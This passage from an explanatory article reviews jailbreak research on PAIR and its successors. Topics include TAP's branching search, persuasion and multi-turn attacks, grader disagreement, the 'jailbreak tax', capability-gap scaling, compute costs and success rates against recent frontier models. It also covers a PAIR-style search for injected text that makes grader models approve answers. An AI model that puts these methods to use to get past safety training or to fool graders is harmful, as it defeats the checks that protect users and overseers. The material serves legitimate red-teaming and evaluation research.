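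*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a later study, was less favourable. It tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests. PAIR ran three streams of depth three, so it produced at most nine answers per request. The researchers graded the results in three ways: keyword matching, which accepts any answer without a listed refusal phrase; a trained classifier, which gives a risk score; and the model Qwen3-30B, which applies StrongREJECT's criteria. They also sent each request once in its original wording.

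| Prompts and grading method | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, keyword matching | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| PAIR, trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| PAIR, StrongREJECT criteria | 8% | 34% | 20% |
| Unaltered requests, keyword matching | 0% | 30% | 8% |
| Unaltered requests, trained classifier | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Unaltered requests, StrongREJECT criteria | 0% | 24% | 0% |

On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on 44 of the 50 requests by keyword matching but on only four by StrongREJECT's criteria. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 34 percent by those criteria, only five requests more than the unaltered wording, even though PAIR had up to nine attempts per request and the unaltered wording had one. Averaged over the three models, PAIR ranked second of the eight attacks by keyword matching and by the trained classifier, but sixth by StrongREJECT's criteria.

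The extra chances may matter a lot. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 a hundred times. Half the requests produced at least one answer that passed StrongREJECT's criteria, or about 42 percent when the answers were judged informally by hand. A fair baseline for their version of PAIR would be to try the original wording nine times, but they did not run this.

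The trained classifier's results look odd because Llama 2 comes out as easier to jailbreak than Vicuna. The classifier comes from the same 2023 work as the BERT judge that Chao and colleagues tested. In their sample, the BERT judge rarely accepted a failed attempt and missed most real jailbreaks, yet here the classifier accepted far more of PAIR's answers than StrongREJECT's criteria did. This suggests that error rates measured on one set of answers can be a poor guide to how a judge will do on another.

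Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once, and nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts under these criteria against human labels. The same model also served as PAIR's in-loop judge. That should probably raise PAIR's score, so it does not readily explain the low figures, although a lenient verdict could have stopped some searches at a weak answer. The study gave PAIR a tenth of its usual budget and used targets of seven or eight billion parameters, so it is better evidence about graders than about PAIR's strength. It does not overturn the good result Souly and colleagues obtained on larger models.

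### Which graders agree with people

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers, both including some obtained with PAIR. Five graders rely on a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that only the grading method differed. Mu ran the sixth, HarmBench's classifier, as released.

JADES did best. It breaks a request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the answer relevant to each, scores them separately and adds up the results. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 percent. StrongREJECT came second, at 89.5 and 93.0 percent agreement, followed by HarmBench. Graders that give a single overall verdict did worse. These included a prompt from JailbreakBench, which is a different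 judge from the Llama Guard set-up in PAIR's 2024 round.

The agreement rate alone can make a grader look better than it is. The second set contains no refusals, and only 73 of its 330 answers are successful jailbreaks, so a grader that marked every answer as unsuccessful would be right 78 percent of the time. The JailbreakBench prompt matched people's judgments on 85.5 percent of this set, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successful were not.

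The researchers who built the first set also proposed JADES, and those who built the second proposed a rival grader, JailMeter. JADES led even on the second set, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation. Both sets are in English and fairly small, and the human labellers of the first sometimes disagreed. Still, the results support splitting a judgement into parts rather than asking a model for one verdict.

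Benchmark developers still have to choose which grading error to tolerate. The group of graders in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4 percent of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones; its developers accepted the false alarms to miss fewer hazards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had the opposite balance on 600 labelled answers, where its three graders together missed 23.6 percent of the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of the failed attempts. The MLCommons developers advise against reading their rates as precise estimates and prefer to compare systems under identical grading. Identical grading allows a fair comparison of attacks only if the grader errs about equally often on each attack's answers, and the reversals that Nguyen and colleagues found give reason to doubt that it does.

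### Whether the answers are any use

Even a careful grader may be unable to tell whether a detailed, confident answer is correct. Checking answers to dangerous requests would take an expert, and researchers would also need to know how well the model could have answered without its safeguards. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mainly in mathematics and biology.

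The researchers made models refuse in three ways. They gave some models a standing instruction to refuse the subject, which the attack could not change. They trained others further on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems around subjects such as bombs, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. As a control, they reworded the same problems around unicorns and magic potions, to check that the strange setting alone did not cause the errors.

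The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy.

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions where the attack got an answer, so refusals do not add to the tax. A tax of zero means the jailbroken model answers as accurately as the original.

Under the standing instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91 percent of its accuracy to PAIR on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The original model solved 93.9 percent of these problems, so this loss leaves it solving about 8 percent. On the hardest level of a set of competition problems, the model lost more than 80 percent of its accuracy to PAIR. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR got past the refusal in over 99 percent of cases, and no attack reduced accuracy by more than 26 percent of its original level. Some other attacks barely reduced accuracy, so the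 refusal training had not destroyed the model's ability to do the work.

PAIR could produce a wrong answer in two ways. The jailbreak may make the target model worse at answering, for instance because it has to keep up a role while it calculates. The attacker model may also have altered the question. If the original problem gives the price of a melon and the rewritten prompt leaves it out, the target model can't work out the correct answer, however good it is at mathematics. The ordinary jailbreak tax includes both effects.

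Nikolić and colleagues saw this risk and ran a second version, "PAIR (don't modify)", in which the attacker model had to leave the question intact and change only the text around it. They charted its results but gave no separate figure. The closest figure they give is for Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a successor to PAIR that tries several branches of prompts at once. TAP's attacker had a similar instruction, and the target model still lost more than 40 percent of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems, about half of PAIR's loss. This suggests that altered questions account for only part of PAIR's accuracy loss. But the two methods also search differently, and an attacker model can fail to follow its instructions. A firmer test would have people check whether each rewritten prompt still poses the original question, then calculate the accuracy loss only on the prompts that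 do.

Work on newer models gives a better idea of how much a jailbreak weakens an answer when the question stays the same. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with biology questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. All 28 jailbreaks were fixed templates or ciphers that needed no language model to construct, so PAIR was not among them and no attacker model could have dropped part of a question.

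Nikolić and colleagues, by contrast, had found no clear fall in the jailbreak tax between Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Changes that the attacker model makes to the questions could explain part of the difference, because a stronger target can decode a harder cipher but cannot recover a number that the attacker left out. If so, a more careful attacker model would reduce PAIR's tax, and developers should not count on poor answers as a safeguard.

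## How PAIR compares with other attacks and fares against newer models

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Two months after PAIR's first version, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) introduced a successor in *Tree of Attacks*, designed to address two weaknesses they had noticed in PAIR. PAIR's parallel streams often began with nearly the same idea, probably because the attacker model starts every stream from the same conversation. Most of its prompts also strayed from the original request, and once one prompt in a stream had strayed, the next was more likely to do so.

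Their method, TAP, lets a conversation branch and drops the weaker branches. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes b new versions of each prompt that survived the previous round.
2. An evaluator model discards the versions that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request.
3. The target model answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the answers. The run stops if one of them counts as a jailbreak.
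4. Otherwise, the program keeps the w highest-scoring prompts and begins another round.

PAIR is the special case in which b is 1 and nothing is discarded. Mehrotra and colleagues set b to 4, w to 10 and the maximum number of rounds to 10, which allows up to 400 queries per request. They compared the two methods on the 50 AdvBench requests from PAIR's first round of experiments, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge for both.

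| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: average queries | TAP: success | TAP: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

These averages include failed runs, so dividing them by the success rate gives the average number of queries per success. On GPT-4o, this is about 52 for PAIR and 17 for TAP. On Claude 3 Opus, the figures are proportionally much closer, at about 229 and 194, which suggests that TAP succeeded more often there largely because it could keep searching after PAIR had used up its 60 queries.

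To see which change mattered more, the researchers removed each in turn and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, TAP's success rate fell from 84 to 48 percent, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per request to make up for having fewer prompts. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the rate was 72 percent and the average number of queries more than doubled, to 55.4.

TAP's lead was smaller when people graded the answers. On GPT-4 Turbo, it shrank from 40 percentage points to 18. One possible reason is that TAP uses GPT-4's scores to decide which prompts to keep, so it selects more strongly than PAIR for answers that GPT-4 scores highly.

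TAP scored much lower in a later comparison, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which allowed it 80 queries on each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests and used HarmBench's classifier as the final grader. TAP succeeded on 36 percent of the requests with GPT-4o and 17 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. It succeeded on 75 percent with Vicuna, while sending the plain request 80 times succeeded on 98 percent. Using only 36 queries, some fixed templates that disguise the request did far better than TAP, and the best of them succeeded on 98 percent with GPT-4o and 60 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han did not test PAIR, but their results are a reason not to treat beating PAIR as proof that a method is strong.

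In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, PAP's rank depended on the grader, as PAIR's did. PAP, which relies on persuasion, had the highest average success rate of the eight attacks by StrongREJECT's criteria, at 52.7 percent. By the trained classifier, its rate was 6.7 percent, a third of the average for all eight.

### The gap between attacker and target

PAIR's success rate depends on the attacker model as well as the algorithm. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used 22 open-weight attackers, all modified so they would not refuse the task, and 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran four attacks: PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which leads the target towards the forbidden answer over several turns. Each attack had up to 25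 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and HarmBench's classifier graded every answer afterwards.

The researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker model scores a and the target scores t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The gap is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target is stronger. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than one from 50 to 55. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues took the most successful attack by each attacker model and fitted a curve of the form

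success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(kδ + c))).

The resulting curve is S-shaped. Success is high when the attacker model is much more capable than the target, falls steeply as the gap narrows, and flattens near zero. The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and c = −0.79.

The strongest attacker model in the study scored about 0.62. With the median values, the curve gives it a success rate of about 31 percent against a target with the same score, 14 percent against one that scores 0.75, and 5 percent against one that scores 0.85. If a tester keeps the same attacker model for years, PAIR's success rate should fall as targets improve, and a low rate may reflect the attacker's age more than the target's safeguards. The curve also implies that a new open-weight model can make older products easier to jailbreak even if those products haven't changed.

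Four early Llama models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were much harder to jailbreak than their MMLU-Pro scores would suggest, and the median curve leaves them out. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily, including some harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B was probably trained on adversarial prompts. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The exceptions show that safety training can make a model harder to jailbreak without making it more capable. This also weakens the forecast, because developers may have put more work into safety training as their models improved, and a comparison across released models cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of capability.

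The researchers also tested how much PAIR's in-loop judge matters by changing the judge while keeping the attacker model fixed, first as Vicuna 7B and then as Llama 3 8B. More capable judges were better at picking out the best prompt, so the top-ranked prompt succeeded more often. But the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed. The judge's feedback apparently did little to improve the prompts, which fits the earlier signs that refinement adds less to PAIR than its name suggests.

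A cheap judge is therefore good enough if a better grader checks all the answers later. An ordinary PAIR run needs a better judge because it stops at the first answer the judge accepts.

### Queries and computation

Most comparisons of attacks count queries, but the computation per query varies widely. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) estimated the computation each attack needs in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. Passing L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations, so the total for a PAIR attempt is the sum of this amount for the target, the attacker model and the judge. A single GCG step, with the 128 candidates used in the paper, takes about as much computation as 131 passes through the target.

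The researchers gave each attack ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests and repeated the experiment ten times. Their third attack picks at random from eight fixed templates. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, were:

| Attack | Success within ten steps | TFLOPs to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Variant of PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |
| Fixed templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 |

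After ten steps PAIR is slightly ahead of the templates, but the templates reach 50 percent success with about 40 percent less computation. The same reversal occurs on Qwen3-4B, where PAIR has a larger lead after ten steps, at 98 to 86 percent. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needs about ten times as much computation as PAIR, whereas JailbreakBench found a ratio in the thousands when it counted queries. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because GCG normally runs for 500 steps and here ran for only ten. Its frequent success in so few steps suggests that this target was not hard to jailbreak.

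This study also uses a much simpler version of PAIR than the original. It has one stream, and the attacker model sees only its latest prompt, the answer and a yes-or-no verdict, and doesn't write an assessment before revising. The figures therefore describe a basic rewriting loop better than they describe PAIR with thirty streams.

The absolute amounts of compute are uncertain too. Ehghaghi and colleagues include the judge in their formula and report that it reads about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per answer. One reading by their eight-billion-parameter judge would take about 29 TFLOPs, more than the 22.8 they report for the entire template attack. Either the published totals leave out the judge or one of the stated quantities is wrong, so the exact ratios between attacks may not be reliable.

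Increasing the target model's size affected PAIR much less than GCG. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version, the computation needed for 50 percent success rose by a factor of 2.5 for PAIR and 20 for GCG. Much of GCG's increase came from the extra computation needed to run a model about fifteen times larger.

### Results on Claude and other recent models

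The most detailed recent results for PAIR come from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with requests from a collection of 7,826, sorted into ten categories of harm and 55 subcategories. PAIR ran eight streams of up to twelve attempts each, with an open-weight Qwen model of 32 billion parameters as the attacker. A fast model scored the answers during the search. Five models from different companies then graded each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed.

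| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests attempted with PAIR | 4,346 | 3,766 |
| Subcategories covered | 38 of 55 | 27 of 55 |
| Successes confirmed by the panel | 333 (7.66%) | 177 (4.70%) |
| Share of flagged successes that the panel confirmed | 15.5% | 29.6% |

The in-loop judge alone would have flagged about 2,150 successes on Opus 4.8 and 600 on Fable 5, or roughly 49 and 16 percent of the requests. These figures come from dividing the confirmed successes by the share of flagged successes that were confirmed, shown in the last row.

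The panel confirmed a much larger share of TAP's flagged successes, 54.4 percent on Opus 4.8 and 59.9 percent on Fable 5. PAIR's longer search may explain some of the difference. It could collect up to 96 answers per request, against at most 36 for TAP at Franco's settings, which gave the judge more chances to flag a false positive. With a stricter judge, PAIR might also have kept searching and found more real jailbreaks.

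Both PAIR campaigns were incomplete, and a software fault stopped the one on Fable 5 partway through. Franco calls the Fable 5 results a lower bound. That is true of the 177 successes, but the 4.70 percent rate could have risen or fallen depending on how hard the remaining requests were.

The missing requests also distort comparisons. PAIR's success rate on cybersecurity requests was 18.5 percent against Opus 4.8 and 0.3 percent against Fable 5. These requests accounted for 134 of its 333 successes against Opus 4.8. On requests involving ethical and social harms, Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, at 9.2 percent to 6.4 percent. Fable 5's overall advantage in this test came mostly from cybersecurity, although the overall rates suggest that it is moderately safer across the board.

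TAP's overall rates were slightly higher than PAIR's, at 8.52 percent on Opus 4.8 and 5.02 percent on Fable 5, but only TAP ran on all 7,826 requests, so the category counts are a fairer comparison. In the four categories that PAIR appears to have covered fully on Opus 4.8, PAIR had 250 confirmed successes and TAP had 233. In the three such categories on Fable 5, PAIR had 156 and TAP had 117. TAP's clear lead in the original comparison therefore did not carry over to these models and settings, though PAIR's search is not necessarily better, because it had the larger budget.

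PAIR's successes on Opus 4.8 were concentrated in the first two rounds, as in the original 2023 experiments, though they were more spread out than TAP's. Fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play rarely worked, with confirmed success rates of 0.17 and 0.04 percent over about 47,000 attempts on each model. Templates that were efficient against Qwen2.5-7B may therefore be useless against a recent Claude model, where attacks that adapt to the target still sometimes succeed.

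The results have several other limits. The institute's laboratory developed HackAgent, the software that ran the attacks, and no one has checked a large sample of the confirmed answers by hand. Across all attacks, the strictest panel member accepted 20.0 percent of the flagged answers, while the most lenient accepted 66.5 percent. The panel saw only answers that the in-loop judge had flagged, so it could not catch any jailbreaks that the judge had missed. The attacker model was also far weaker than its targets, which should lower success rates, according to Panfilov and colleagues.

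Franco later tested Claude Fable 5.1 but abandoned the PAIR campaign because of its cost. TAP succeeded on 8.75 percent of requests, more than on Fable 5, and PAP's success rate rose from 0.42 to 7.63 percent. These tests used a newer attacker model, so the change of target may not fully explain the increases. The increases still suggest that PAIR's results on one version may not hold for the next.

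In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests, including PAIR, on more than 120 models. They left the providers' content filters on, since users encounter the models that way. On a scale where 100 is safest, Claude 4.5 scored 96 on the PAIR test, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38, Gemini 3 scored 20 and GPT-4o scored 5. The low scores for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 show that newer models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak.

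The *AI Security Leaderboard* tests, which did not use PAIR, showed a similar divide among later models. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one area of misuse. They found many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### PAIR as a baseline and a research tool

Researchers now also use PAIR as a fixed attack while they change one other part of a test to see what difference it makes. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions that tell red-teamers what to look for. They chose PAIR because its refinement step is reproducible and it is neither the weakest nor the strongest method available.

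The researchers took five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An attacker model followed each of the 45 resulting versions to write 100 prompts, which PAIR then refined against each of five open-weight targets. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the answers, and a score of at least 6 out of 10 counted as a success, whereas the 2023 PAIR paper required a 10.

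Attacks succeeded 18.3 percent of the time when the instructions named only a broad area of harm, 16.1 percent when they named a narrower area, and 17.3 percent when they named a specific harm within it. Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded 15.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for those that did not. In a statistical model of all the attacks, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

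The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The comparison between instructions with and without examples rests on five original texts that also differed in other ways. The instructions also shaped the starting prompts that PAIR received, so some of the differences may reflect the content of the attacker model's requests rather than how well they were written. Still, the study gives a good reason to publish the instructions along with any success rate, including one from PAIR.

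PAIR's loop can also test defences against prompt injection, in which text a model is supposed to process contains instructions meant to control it. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) looked at models that grade other models' answers. An answer might contain a line designed to make the grader approve it. Developers train many models to give less authority to the output of software tools than to a user's message, so Gros and Gleave expected that presenting the answer as tool output would protect the grader.

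The researchers adapted PAIR to search for text that would fool the grader. In each of seven rounds, the attacker model proposed a single text to use on every question, saw how often it worked on 20 of them, read a few of the grader's replies and tried again. The researchers ran 18 searches for each combination of grader, task and defence, then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions. Every search attacked the defence being tested, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier tests of PAIR against SmoothLLM, which reused prompts found on undefended models.

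Presenting the answer as tool output did not give the expected protection. It made attacks clearly more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons across seven models and three grading tasks, and clearly less successful in one. When GPT-5.4 marked school mathematics, the average success rate was 28 percent if everything was in a single user message and 60 percent if the answer was presented as tool output. A written warning not to trust the answer lowered the rate to 2 percent in an ordinary message, but the rate with tool output was still 63 percent.

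Gros and Gleave also found large differences between searches run under the same conditions. Some produced text that fooled the grader almost every time, and others produced nothing that worked. With only one search against each defence, they could easily have ranked the defences in the wrong order.
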